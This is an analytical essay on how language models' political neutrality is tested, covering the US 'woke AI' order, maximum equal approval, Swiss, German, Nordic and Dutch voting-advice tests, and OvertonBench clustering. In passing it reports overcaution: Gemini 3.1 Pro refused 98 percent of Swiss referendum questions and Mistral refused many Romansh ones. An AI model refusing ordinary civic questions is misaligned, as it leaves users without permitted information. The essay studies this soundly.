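The US government requires the language models it buys to be neutral but does not define the sides they must be neutral between. The executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets out two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) gives federal agencies guidance on applying them. Under the second principle, models must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

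The guidance lists no viewpoints to balance, defines no midpoint and sets no passing score. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the order does name "diversity, equity, and inclusion" as an example of an ideological bias or social agenda. But support for diversity programmes is also one side of an ordinary political dispute, so a balance test on that topic would require a model to represent that side.

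The guidance mostly requires paperwork. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documentation about the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report biased outputs. They may also ask for the results of bias evaluations, which the guidance says could include "testing prompt pairs for politically-oriented topics." A vendor could therefore submit a test like Anthropic's, with sides and topics that the vendor chose.

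The missing definition could still have consequences, because an agency can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation of the two principles. Agencies must enforce these principles when they buy language models, according to Department of Energy (2026) guidance. Vought's guidance expires after two years unless the government extends it.

### Maximum equal approval

In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray of the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley proposes a definition that can be tested on people from each side. He argues that an answer to a controversial question should satisfy the same percentage of people on each side, and that this percentage should be as high as possible. He calls this maximum equal approval.

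Stray and colleagues later formalised the idea. Let s₁ and s₂ be the two sides' average approval of an answer, from 0 to 1. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

neutral answer = the answer on the frontier that minimises |s₁ − s₂|

Suppose three answers about gun control get these invented scores:

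| Answer | Supporters of stricter laws | Supporters of gun rights |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| R | 0.75 | 0.48 |

P is the neutral answer. P and Q are equally balanced, but both sides prefer P, so Q is not on the frontier. R is on the frontier because the first side likes it most, but its gap of 0.27 between the two sides is too large for R to be neutral.

Now suppose gun rights supporters are split into two equally large factions, one that would keep existing gun laws and one that would repeal most of them. P's approval is 0.84 in the first faction and 0.52 in the second, which averages 0.68. Another answer, T, includes the case for repeal and gets 0.64 approval from every group.

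| Answer | Stricter laws | Gun rights, combined | Keep existing laws | Repeal most laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| T | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

With two sides, answer P scores higher than answer T with both, so T is not on the Pareto frontier. When the same opinions are grouped into three sides, T joins the frontier because the repeal faction prefers it. T also becomes the neutral answer, because its scores are equal across the three sides while P's range from 0.52 to 0.84.

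Stray and colleagues say that their definition extends to more than two sides if the evaluator chooses a suitable way to measure imbalance. One option they list is to maximise the approval of the least satisfied side. Under this rule, treating two factions as separate sides changes nothing if they approve of every answer equally, a useful property that plain coverage lacks. If the factions differ, dividing them can lower the minimum but never raise it, because a side's average is never below that of its least satisfied faction.

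To test the definition, Stray and colleagues selected 20 disputed US issues and found a standard poll question for each, such as whether to impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. Participants chose their side by answering the poll question. The researchers adapted 200 prompts from Reddit posts and generated eight answers to each: five default answers from different models, one argument for each side, and one balanced answer with a short paragraph per side. Each of the 7,434 American participants rated four answers.

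The balanced answers written by GPT-5.4 had an average approval of 0.68 on the conservative side and 0.69 on the liberal side. They came closest to maximum equal approval on 60 percent of the issues. GPT-5.4's default answers scored 0.60 and 0.72. Grok 4.1's default answers had almost no gap, at 0.60 and 0.61, but they reached the frontier, where no other answer pleases both sides more, on only one issue in twenty. If balance were scored only by the gap, Grok's default answers would have rated about as high as the balanced answers.

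On most issues, each side approved of balanced answers almost as much as answers that argued for its own side. The average drop in approval was less than 10 percent for each side. On abortion, though, conservatives' approval dropped by 26 percent, which the researchers attribute to disapproval of including the other side at all.

The experiment cannot show whether people with a third position felt represented, because participants had to choose between two. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that an issue may have more than two major positions and suggest finding them with a clustering method that guarantees proportional representation. Researchers would then have to choose the number of positions, k, instead of the sides. Any sufficiently like-minded group that makes up at least 1/k of the population is entitled to representation. If k is 2, a group needs half the population. The 5 percent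 of people with a mixed view on gun control in the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues would need k to be at least 20.

Equal approval also gives a small side more influence per person than a large one. Stray and colleagues defend this as protection for minorities, although they accept that other cases might call for approval in proportion to each side's size. Another objection is that popular answers may be false. They reply that people will object to misleading arguments from the other side, which should push answers towards accuracy, but they leave testing this to future research.

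### Why neutrality may only be approximate

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no test can find a truly neutral answer, because the political spectrum has no neutral point. Views between left and right are political positions too. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger, and even the ideal of neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance. Training data and human feedback add further biases.

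They still think some answers come closer to neutrality than others and describe eight ways to approximate it. Four apply to single answers: refusing, giving related information without answering directly, presenting all reasonable views, and labelling an answer's bias. Three apply to a whole system: treating all users alike, mirroring each user's views, and documenting the system's leanings. The last is to have many models with different biases so that users can compare them.

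Two tests can disagree about a model because they approximate neutrality in different ways. OpenAI penalises unjustified refusals and amplifying a user's slant, while Fisher and colleagues list both refusal and mirroring as possible forms of neutrality. Anthropic's even-handedness score is closest to measuring whether a model treats all users alike, and the *Washington Post* tested for something like presenting all reasonable views, but with only two views.

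Fisher and colleagues also classified models' answers to political opinion questions. GPT-4o presented multiple reasonable views in 99.3 percent of its answers, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in 20.8 percent. GPT-4o did the classification, and it agreed with human annotators on only 75 percent of a small sample. The contrast with the *Post*'s result for GPT-5.5 is still striking, though the models, prompts and questions all differed.

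The argument against a neutral midpoint is convincing, but it applies more to Model Slant, which needs a point at which people see no lean, than to maximum equal approval, which needs only two groups and their ratings. The result of maximum equal approval may still be a political position, but the evaluator does not have to decide in advance where the centre is.

### The case for two sides

A test with two sides makes the most sense when people have two options. In a referendum or a final vote on a bill, the options are yes and no, and most US general elections are effectively a choice between two parties. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with such a choice needs a fair case for each option, even if voters have several reasons for choosing between them. Giving each side equal weight also prevents an evaluator from favouring one side by splitting its arguments into more categories.

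Using two sides also leaves more raters in each group. Stray and colleagues collected 29,736 evaluations of 1,600 answers, or about 19 per answer. That is nine or ten raters per side if the sides are equal, whereas six equal groups would have about three each. Even with two sides, the researchers had to combine answers to different prompts to get reliable averages.

Their data offer some support for a single left–right axis. The main pattern in participants' positions across the 20 issues matched the divide between liberals and conservatives. But attitudes to labour unions and the death penalty were almost unrelated to that divide, and many participants held a mixture of liberal and conservative positions. Defining the two sides separately for each issue, as Stray and colleagues do, avoids assuming that everyone who approves of unions also opposes the death penalty.

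## Political tests with many parties

Most democracies have more than two sizeable parties, and in many of them people can use a voting-advice application before an election. This online questionnaire compares a voter's answers on current issues with those of parties or candidates. Researchers now give these questionnaires to language models to measure how close a model's answers are to those of six, eight or fifteen parties instead of two sides.

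### Agreement scores and political maps

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, which a federal agency publishes before each major election, had 38 statements for the 2025 federal election, according to *A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (2025). Parties and voters can agree, disagree or stay neutral, and each voter gets a percentage match with every party. Switzerland's Smartvote and Denmark's Kandidattest offer four answers, from strong support to strong opposition. The Kandidattest uses this formula:

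agreement = 1 − (distance between the two sets of answers ÷ largest possible distance)

The scale has a hidden neutral position in the middle, so "agree" is one step from "strongly agree" and two steps from "disagree". Suppose one candidate differs from a voter on only one question, answering "disagree" where the voter answers "agree". That candidate is two steps away. A second candidate differs on three questions, answering "strongly agree" where the voter answers "agree", and is three steps away. The first candidate is therefore the better match. If the step between "agree" and "strongly agree" were half as long, the second candidate's distance would fall to 1.5, making the second candidate the better match.

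*Hidden Distances* (Knudsen, Høst-Madsen and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens, using real candidates' answers and simulated voters. With all answers unchanged, doubling that step changed the best-matching party for 21.9 percent of the voters. Short steps helped parties whose candidates take strong positions, such as the green party Alternativet, and long steps helped the Social Democrats. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how small changes to the distance formula, the weights and the questions had similar effects in Smartvote data.

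Some formulas square the differences. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, scored models on Smartvote, where the four answers have the values 0, 25, 75 and 100, with:

agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared difference ÷ 100²)

Suppose a model answers 0 and 100 to two questions. One party answers 100 to both, and a more moderate party answers 75 to both. The model differs from each party by 50 points on average, but because the score squares the differences, its agreement is 50 with the first party and 69 with the moderate one. Barmettler acknowledges that squaring may slightly favour centrist parties, but found the same left-to-right pattern without it.

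Researchers also place models on maps of politicians' views. They run politicians' answers through principal component analysis, which finds the few combinations of questions on which the politicians differ most, and then calculate where a model's answers would fall. The party nearest to a model on the map can be one it seldom agrees with. For example, a left-wing party might answer yes to all ten questions, a right-wing party no to all ten, and a centrist party yes to only the first five. A model that says yes to three of the first five and four of the last five gives seven left-wing answers, which is closer to the centrist party's five than to the left-wing party's ten. Yet it agrees with the left-wing party on seven questions and with the centrist party on only four.

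### The same six parties under two instruments

Barmettler's comparison of two Swiss tests shows how much a result can change while the parties stay the same. From left to right, the six parties are the Social Democrats (SP), the Greens, the Green Liberals (GLP), Die Mitte ("the Centre"), the Liberals (FDP) and the Swiss People's Party (SVP). Barmettler gave the 2023 Smartvote questionnaire to 72 models and kept 66 after removing a duplicate and models with too few usable answers. He compared these 66 with 184 elected members of the lower house of parliament.

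All 66 models fell in a small area on the centre-left of the map, nearest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. However, their agreement scores were generally highest for the Social Democrats and Greens and lowest for the SVP. For each model, Barmettler calculated the rank correlation between agreement and the parties' left-to-right order, where −1 means that agreement falls with every step to the right. The average for eight leading models was −0.77.

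Nine leading models then voted on 48 national referenda from March 2021 to March 2026, after reading a short official summary of each. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 percent of the time in the main test, which left eight models to analyse. Their average correlation was +0.34, and the correlation rose for all eight (p = 0.008, the lowest value the test can give with eight pairs). Five of the eight agreed most with Die Mitte. The models had agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referenda.

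| | Questionnaire | Referenda |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Six | Same six |
| Questions | 67 general policy questions | 48 specific proposals |
| Possible answers | Four | Yes or no |
| Party's position | Its elected members' answers | Its official voting recommendation |
| Arguments for and against | Included | Not in the main test |
| Agreement formula | Squared difference | Share of matching votes |
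| Average rank correlation | −0.77 | +0.34 |

The six parties stayed the same, so the shift comes from the change of test rather than the choice of categories, but the tests differ in several ways at once. Barmettler's preferred explanation is that models favour progressive principles but hesitate when a specific proposal has drawbacks. Parties on the left recommend change more often, so a model that rejects more proposals will agree with them less, even if its political views haven't changed.

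Two models fit that explanation well. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only 3 of the 48 referenda, and Mistral Large on 8. Grok rejected 91 percent of the progressive proposals and 94 percent of the conservative ones, while Mistral rejected 78 and 88 percent. A model that always votes no agrees with each party exactly as often as that party recommends a no, so its agreement scores reflect how often the parties oppose proposals rather than its own ideology. The explanation fits the other six models less well, since they approved between 45 and 65 percent of the proposals.

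Another possibility is that some models remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority of Swiss voters 97.9 percent of the time. Barmettler argues that memory could not explain the shift between parties, but a model that reproduced every result would favour the parties that win most often, because it would agree with each party exactly as often as that party's side had won. Barmettler found no significant drop in accuracy on referenda held after a model's release, though the two models with the most such votes had only eight each.

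Models do not always move towards the centre when they judge specific proposals. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen, Burakowski and colleagues (2026) had older and mostly small models vote on 2,701 Dutch, 10,584 Norwegian and 2,480 Spanish parliamentary motions. In all three countries, the models agreed most with parties on the left. Chen and colleagues showed them only the clauses that propose action, not the supporting arguments, so the costs may have been less apparent than in a Swiss referendum. When they attributed the same motions to different parties, GPT-4o mini supported the motions less if the named party was on the right.

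### The same referendum in four languages

Barmettler also presented the referenda in German, French, Italian and Romansh, which about 60,000 people speak regularly. The table gives results for five of the models, in percent.

| Model | Same answer in every language | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98 | 48 | 48 | 46 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94 | 50 | 46 | 50 | 48 |
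| Grok 4.20 | 83 | 6 | 17 | 10 | 13 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58 | 65 | 54 | 94 | 58 |
| Mistral Large | 50 | 17 | 19 | 38 | 82 |

Mistral refused 42 percent of the Romansh questions, and its 82 percent would drop to about 48 percent if those refusals counted as votes against. Gemini declined 98 percent of the short German summaries, 54 percent of the short Romansh summaries, and 13 percent of the German texts that included the full arguments. The differences between German and French answers did not follow the voting divide between German-speaking and French-speaking Switzerland, so the models do not seem to have been imitating local opinion.

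### What a left–right split would hide

The six-party scores show that the Swiss models moved mostly to Die Mitte and the FDP, not to the SVP. In a test with only two blocs, like the *Washington Post* test, this would look like a move from left to right.

A two-bloc score can also look balanced when the advice is very narrow. In October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with two voting-advice applications. *AP warns* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2025) reports that the far-right PVV or the green-left alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came top in more than 56 percent of cases. *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (Dutch News, 2025) puts the PVV's share at 30 percent and GroenLinks-PvdA's at 25. Those shares suggest only a slight lean to the right, but the chatbots almost never recommended four other parties, including the Christian Democrats,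 even to voters whose positions perfectly matched those of one of these parties (University of Amsterdam, 2025).

The clearest results by both party and bloc come from Germany. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, took 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 federal election and gave Gemini 3 Flash their views on taxes, immigration and climate change, with the importance they attached to each. Gemini then recommended a party to each person. As a benchmark, the researchers used a formula that adds up the voter's distance from a party on the three issues, weighted by importance:

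distance from a party = Σ importance × |voter's position − party's position|

The party positions came from a survey of political scientists. Gemini chose the same party as the formula for 68 percent of voters. But it recommended the far-right AfD to 29 percent of voters, compared with 19 percent under the formula. It recommended the far-left Die Linke to fewer than 2 percent, compared with 5 percent under the formula.

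Most of Gemini's disagreements with the formula stayed within the left or right bloc. Nearly all of its extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula matched with the conservative CDU/CSU or the liberal FDP, and it recommended the centre-left SPD to most of those matched with Die Linke. A left–right score would therefore count most of Gemini's departures from the formula as correct, including advice to vote for the AfD instead of a mainstream conservative party. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the formula matched with the SPD but Gemini matched with the CDU/CSU. The formula is also an imperfect standard, because three issues cannot cover everything that matters to a voter.

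Changing the blocs would change that conclusion. Atkinson and Saproza place the SPD on the left and the FDP on the right. *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026), whose data include Wahl-O-Mat answers, sorts parties into left, centre and right instead. If an evaluator put the SPD and FDP in a centre group, Gemini's switches from Die Linke to the SPD and from the FDP to the AfD would all cross a boundary, and the same advice would look much less accurate.

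### Why Swedish and Danish results seem to clash

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether chatbots favour any party. Researchers in Sweden found that they do not, while researchers in Denmark found that they do.

In the Swedish study, *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write about 107 political proposals. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as speeches and social media posts, and with neutral, positive and negative wordings, which produced about 148,000 texts. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each text on a scale from +2 (entirely in favour) to −2 (entirely against), but human coders have not finished checking the labels.

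To compare models with parties, Bruinsma and colleagues averaged the labels for the neutral wordings, scoring each from −2 (entirely against) to +2 (entirely in favour). When asked to write about introducing a third legal gender, for example, Grok 4.3 produced 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 neutral, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Its position is therefore (22 + 1 − 17 − 40) ÷ 74 = −0.46. The other models averaged +0.83.

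The researchers then calculated each model's average distance from eight parties over the 97 proposals on which all eight had a known position. The table shows the distances for three of the parties. The last two columns average the published distances for two groups: the Left Party, Greens and Social Democrats, and the four parties behind the 2022–2026 government.

| Model | Social Democrats | Center Party | Moderates | Left bloc | Right bloc |
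|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 1.60 | 1.58 | 1.67 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.45 | 1.58 | 1.60 | 1.56 | 1.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.49 | 1.54 | 1.58 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| Mistral Large | 1.45 | 1.54 | 1.59 | 1.55 | 1.67 |
| GPT | 1.52 | 1.52 | 1.56 | 1.64 | 1.63 |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.49 | 1.66 | 1.49 | 1.71 | 1.58 |

The Social Democrats were the nearest party to every model, but no model was significantly closer to one party than to another. Grok was more conservative than the other models on migration, crime and gender. It was also the only model clearly closer to the right bloc, although its nearest party, by a tiny margin, was the Social Democrats, who lead the left bloc.

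These distances are a weak test of party preference. Each party's position on a proposal is scored −2, −1, 1 or 2, so a neutral text, which scores 0, matches no party. A model that wrote only neutral texts would be between 1 and 2 points from every party, and closest to whichever party had the mildest positions. All the distances in the study fall within that range. The problem is greatest for GPT, which wrote mostly neutral texts on 77 of the 107 proposals.

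Danish researchers Stephanie Brandl, Mathias Wessel Tromborg and Frederik Hjorth ran two tests in February and March 2026. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, they first had models answer a Danish voting-advice questionnaire, and the answers were close to those of the Social Democrats and Alternativet. They then asked chatbots to recommend parties to fictitious voters created from real candidates' answers. The chatbots favoured the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, the Denmark Democrats or the centre-right Venstre as their first choice.

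The task matters, because these two Danish tests point to different parties. A third task, in *Who Would Chatbots Vote For?* (2024), gave another result. For the 2024 European Parliament elections in Denmark, chatbots' recommendation scores averaged 7.6 for the Social Democrats and 7.2 for Venstre, but only 5.6 for the Moderates and 5.5 for the Red–Green Alliance. The models were older, so the task may not explain the whole difference.

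The Danish and Swedish results also disagree partly because the Danish advice test counts first choices, while the Swedish test averages distances. Counting only first choices can make a party the winner with every model even if it leads by only a few hundredths of a point. If Bruinsma and colleagues had reported only the nearest party, the Social Democrats would have come first with all six models, and the Swedish result would have looked like strong favouritism.

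There is less evidence that the country matters. Chen and colleagues used one method in three countries and found the models closest to the left in each. Results for Sweden aren't always even-handed either. *LLMs' Leaning in European Elections* (2025) scored models' choices in ten European elections only as left, right or refused. GPT-4o's results for Sweden were 41 left, none right and 59 refused. But because both parties count as left, the score cannot distinguish support for the Social Democrats from support for the Left Party. Researchers would have to run the Danish advice test in Sweden or the Swedish writing test in Denmark to separate the effects of country and task.

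### How the set of parties moves the middle

The Swedish and Danish findings appear to clash partly because they label similar positions differently. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Bruinsma describes the models as "somewhere towards the middle" of Swedish politics. The Danish researchers describe models near the Social Democrats and Alternativet as being at the centre or to its left. In both countries, the models' own output came close to a centre-left party.

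The middle also depends on which parties the evaluator includes. If the 184 Swiss politicians in Barmettler's sample stood in order of party from left to right, the middle two would belong to Die Mitte. Without the 58 members of the SVP, the middle two would belong to the Green Liberals. A model with the same views as the Green Liberals would therefore be left of centre if the SVP were included and exactly in the centre if it were not.

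Sweden's Center Party has a similar effect on the bloc averages. If an evaluator puts it in the left bloc, GPT's average distance is 1.61 from the left and 1.63 from the right. If the evaluator puts it in the right bloc, the distances are 1.64 and 1.61. GPT's nearest bloc therefore changes from left to right even though its texts stay the same. The gaps are too small to suggest a real preference, but they could change a headline about which side a chatbot is on.

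Parties also merge and split, which can move the average position. Suppose five parties have positions of 1, 2, 5, 7 and 9 on a left–right scale, for an average of 4.8. If the first two merge at 1.5, the average rises to about 5.6, and a model at 5 goes from slightly right of the average to slightly left of it. If the five parties were equally popular, weighting by vote share would keep the average at 4.8, for the same reason that prevalence weighting can protect a coverage score. The Dutch parties GroenLinks and PvdA merged during the period Chen and colleagues studied, so the researchers combined their votes and entered a zero whenever the two parties had disagreed.

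German researchers have made different choices about small parties. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) collected the Wahl-O-Mat answers of 67 parties but analysed only the major ones in the federal parliament. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, kept all 64 parties from four federal elections because it tests whether a model knows each party's positions. That list suits a test of knowledge, but in a test of balance that gave each party equal weight, dozens of parties with few voters would largely determine where the middle was.

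The set of parties also varies by country. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test with the two main US parties, every model leaned towards the Democrats. They suggest that the models look more central in Sweden because Swedish politics is further to the left on matters such as tax and welfare.

An outside scale can make the political middle more stable. In the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, political scientists place European parties on a common left–right scale, and its midpoint doesn't change when an evaluator adds or drops a party. Chen and colleagues used these ratings to put models and parties on one map. But they had to estimate how votes relate to ratings from the 9 to 15 parties in each parliament, so a different set of parties could still change the models' positions.

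## Viewpoints found by clustering people's votes

An evaluator can also derive the categories from the votes of the people being represented. Poole-Dayan and colleagues do this in their benchmark, OvertonBench, by clustering participants' votes on one another's opinions. The evaluator doesn't have to choose categories in advance, such as two sides or six parties, but the clusters still depend on the algorithm and its settings.

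### How Polis forms opinion groups

The method comes from Polis, an open-source platform for public consultation that dates from 2012 and helped Taiwan debate how to regulate Uber. Participants see short statements one at a time and agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements of their own. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), in *Polis*, describe how the software turns the votes into groups:

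1. Code "agree" as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0. Drop anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements.
2. Where someone did not see a statement, fill the gap with the average vote on it.
3. Use principal component analysis to place everyone on a two-dimensional map. Move people with few votes outwards, because the averages in step 2 pull them towards the centre.
4. Run k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k groups around k centres, for every k from 2 to 5.
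5. Keep the k with the best silhouette score.

The silhouette score compares a person's average distance from the rest of their own group, a, with their average distance from the nearest other group, b:

silhouette = (b − a) ÷ the larger of a and b

It is close to 1 for someone deep inside a well-separated group, 0 for someone on the boundary between two groups, and negative for someone closer to another group than to their own.

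The limit of five groups is a design choice rather than a finding about public opinion. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), which analyses 119 Polis conversations, notes that official reports and news stories routinely lead with the number of groups. Polis starts each round of calculation from the results of the last one, so nobody can reproduce its exported groups from the votes alone. *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) adds that principal component analysis was not designed for binary data, and that k-means can put people in a group whose centre is far from their own position. The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, acknowledges on its *Opinion Group* page that there is no one "right way" to detect such groups.

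The choice of method can affect how well represented people feel. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which participants felt better represented by a summary from a social-choice algorithm than by one from Polis.

### How OvertonBench adapts the method

Poole-Dayan and colleagues recruited 1,208 people to match the US population by age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each person answered three of 60 questions, so about 60 people answered each question. Fifteen questions are political and come from Model Slant, the test of perceived partisan lean. The other 45 come from PRISM, a collection of questions from people around the world, and include "Do you believe in God?" and "Is piracy theft?"

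For each question, participants wrote a short opinion and rated from 1 to 5 how well eight models' answers represented their perspective. They then voted on at least ten opinions by other participants. To give the earliest participants something to vote on, the researchers added ten opinions from a pilot study to each political question. For the PRISM questions, a language model wrote eight opinions instead.

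The clustering differs from the original Polis method in two ways. First, it leaves missing votes blank and measures the distance between two people using only the statements both voted on, scaled to allow for how much each person voted. Second, it replaces the limit of five groups with a starting maximum of 10 or 20, gives people who are far from every centre a new cluster, and merges clusters that are very similar.

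For each question, the researchers tried 54 combinations of settings: two maximum numbers of clusters, three distance thresholds, three outlier thresholds and three minimum cluster sizes (1, 3 and 5). They ran each combination five times and kept the one with the best silhouette score. Coverage is the share of these clusters that reach the pass mark of 4. A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage over the questions.

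### Scores for the eight models

The table shows scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question. All eight models are now outdated.

| Model | All 60 questions | All 60, weighted by prevalence | 15 political questions | 45 other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.417 | 0.530 | 0.219 | 0.492 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.404 | 0.440 | 0.309 | 0.433 |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.397 | 0.519 | 0.289 | 0.433 |
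| GPT-4.1 | 0.397 | 0.492 | 0.268 | 0.442 |
| o4-mini | 0.393 | 0.486 | 0.358 | 0.395 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.387 | 0.442 | 0.226 | 0.445 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.384 | 0.484 | 0.261 | 0.427 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.350 | 0.429 | 0.282 | 0.367 |

Poole-Dayan and colleagues summarise the scores in the first column as 0.35 to 0.41, far below the maximum of 1. Even if a viewpoint counts as covered when any of the eight models represents it, the score is only 0.687. It is less certain how the models rank than that their scores are low, because only Gemma differs significantly from the average in the first column.

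Prevalence weighting moves DeepSeek R1 from second place to seventh. Both columns use the same questions, answers, ratings and clusters, so the drop comes only from the change in what the score measures.

Changing the questions has a larger effect. DeepSeek V3 ranks last on the political questions and first on the others, while o4-mini ranks first on the political questions and second from last on the others. DeepSeek V3 leads overall partly because three quarters of the questions are not political. If the two sets counted equally, o4-mini would score 0.377 and DeepSeek V3 would score 0.356.

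The political questions also have more clusters, 9.6 on average compared with 7.1 for the other questions, but that probably isn't the main reason for the reversal. All eight models are scored on the same clusters for any given question, and the correlation between the number of clusters and a model's coverage averages only −0.17. The reversal also appears with prevalence weighting, where o4-mini scores 0.540 and V3 scores 0.269 on the political questions, compared with 0.468 and 0.617 on the others.

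### Viewpoints held by one person

The political questions have between 3 and 19 clusters each, and 12 of the 15 have more than the five that Polis allows. With about 60 people per question, many of these clusters must be small. Each person in a covered cluster adds about 0.017 to the prevalence-weighted score, so comparing a model's two published scores on a question shows how many people its covered clusters contain.

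| Question | Model | Clusters covered | People in those clusters | Coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate policy | o4-mini | 1 of 4 | 49 of 61 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Climate policy | DeepSeek R1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 61 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Russia as an ally | Llama 4 Maverick | 4 of 8 | 51 of 59 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Russia as an ally | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4 of 8 | 4 of 59 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
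| Gay conversion therapy | o4-mini | 5 of 13 | 53 of 61 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Gay conversion therapy | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 of 13 | 50 of 61 | 0.15 | 0.82 |

On climate policy, o4-mini argued for strict rules on carbon emissions, as 49 participants did. DeepSeek R1 covered only the view of a cluster of three people, who wanted regulation balanced against its economic cost. Both models score 0.25 because each covered one of the four viewpoints.

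On Russia, Claude covered half the viewpoints, but each of those four clusters contains only one person. The gap between o4-mini and Claude on conversion therapy also depends on one-person clusters. The two clusters Claude covered hold 50 of the 61 participants, and the other 11 clusters hold one person each. Every model covered the large majority of participants, and the models differ only in how many one-person clusters they also covered. If the evaluators had ignored one-person clusters, all eight models would have scored 1.0 on this question instead of between 0.15 and 0.38.

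Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe tiny clusters as rare. But by the same arithmetic, at least 42 of the 144 clusters on the political questions have only one member, and 11 of the 15 questions have at least one such cluster. The method of choosing settings may encourage this, because moving an unusual voter into a separate cluster makes the rest of the original cluster more alike, which can raise the average silhouette score.

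The poster for Poole-Dayan and colleagues' paper shows how much one person can affect a coverage score. It includes only three clusters for the climate question, of 49, 3 and 8 people. These add up to 60, but the scores in the paper imply 61 participants, so the missing fourth cluster appears to be one person. Without that person, o4-mini's coverage rises from 0.25 to 0.33, although its answer and everyone's ratings are unchanged. Its weighted score rises only from 0.80 to 0.82.

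Because of the pass mark, splitting a group into one-person clusters can also change the score. If 60 percent of a large group rate an answer 4 and the rest rate it 3, the group fails, but 60 percent of its members would pass as separate clusters.

Counting these clusters is defensible because one person in 60 could represent millions of Americans, and unweighted coverage is meant to include rare views. However, a single respondent is weak evidence that a view is reasonable or widely held, and the researchers cannot tell an unusual opinion from careless voting. Chance also partly determines which rare views appear. A random sample of 60 people has about a 30 percent chance of missing a view held by 2 percent of the population.

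Prevalence weighting almost removes the effect of one-person clusters, but it makes the score depend heavily on the largest cluster. The gun-control example with scores of 0.33 and 0.66 is o4-mini's actual result, and the other seven models covered none of the six viewpoints. Gun control and climate policy together account for about two thirds of o4-mini's weighted lead over the runner-up, Llama 3.3, on the political questions.

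### Pluralism and perceived slant

Model Slant ranks o4-mini as the second most politically slanted model, but o4-mini is the most pluralistic on the political questions in OvertonBench. Poole-Dayan and colleagues compared the two tests on the seven models and 15 questions that both include. The correlation between the tests' scores was −0.41, meaning models with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted towards Democrats.

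Seven models are too few to establish a trade-off. The 95 percent confidence interval for a correlation of this size runs from about −0.89 to 0.50, so the true relationship could be positive. The reported rank correlation implies that the more pluralistic model was the more slanted one in 13 of the 21 possible pairs and the less slanted one in the other eight.

Sakhawat and colleagues cite the correlation as proof that pluralism is more than safe, centrist output. That conclusion is right, but it follows from the definitions alone. A centrist answer can look neutral while omitting minority views, and an answer that strongly supports carbon limits can clearly lean to one side and satisfy the 49 people who agree with it.

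The comparison also can't show the effect of replacing two parties with many clusters. Although the questions are the same, Model Slant measures which way an answer leans, while OvertonBench measures whether people feel represented by it.

### Predicted ratings and the case of Gemini 3 Pro

New models appear faster than researchers can recruit participants, so Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro predict the ratings. This LLM judge predicts each rating from the participant's written opinion and their ratings of other models' answers to the same question. Its predictions are off by an average of 0.66 points on the five-point scale, compared with 0.70 for an average of the participant's other ratings.

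The reported rank correlation between predicted and human scores is 0.88. This figure comes from replacing one model's human ratings with predictions at a time, so seven of the eight scores in each ranking were still human. When all eight scores are predicted, the correlation with the human ranking is only about 0.26. The main reason is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the judge ranked first and people ranked seventh. Without Claude, the correlation is about 0.68.

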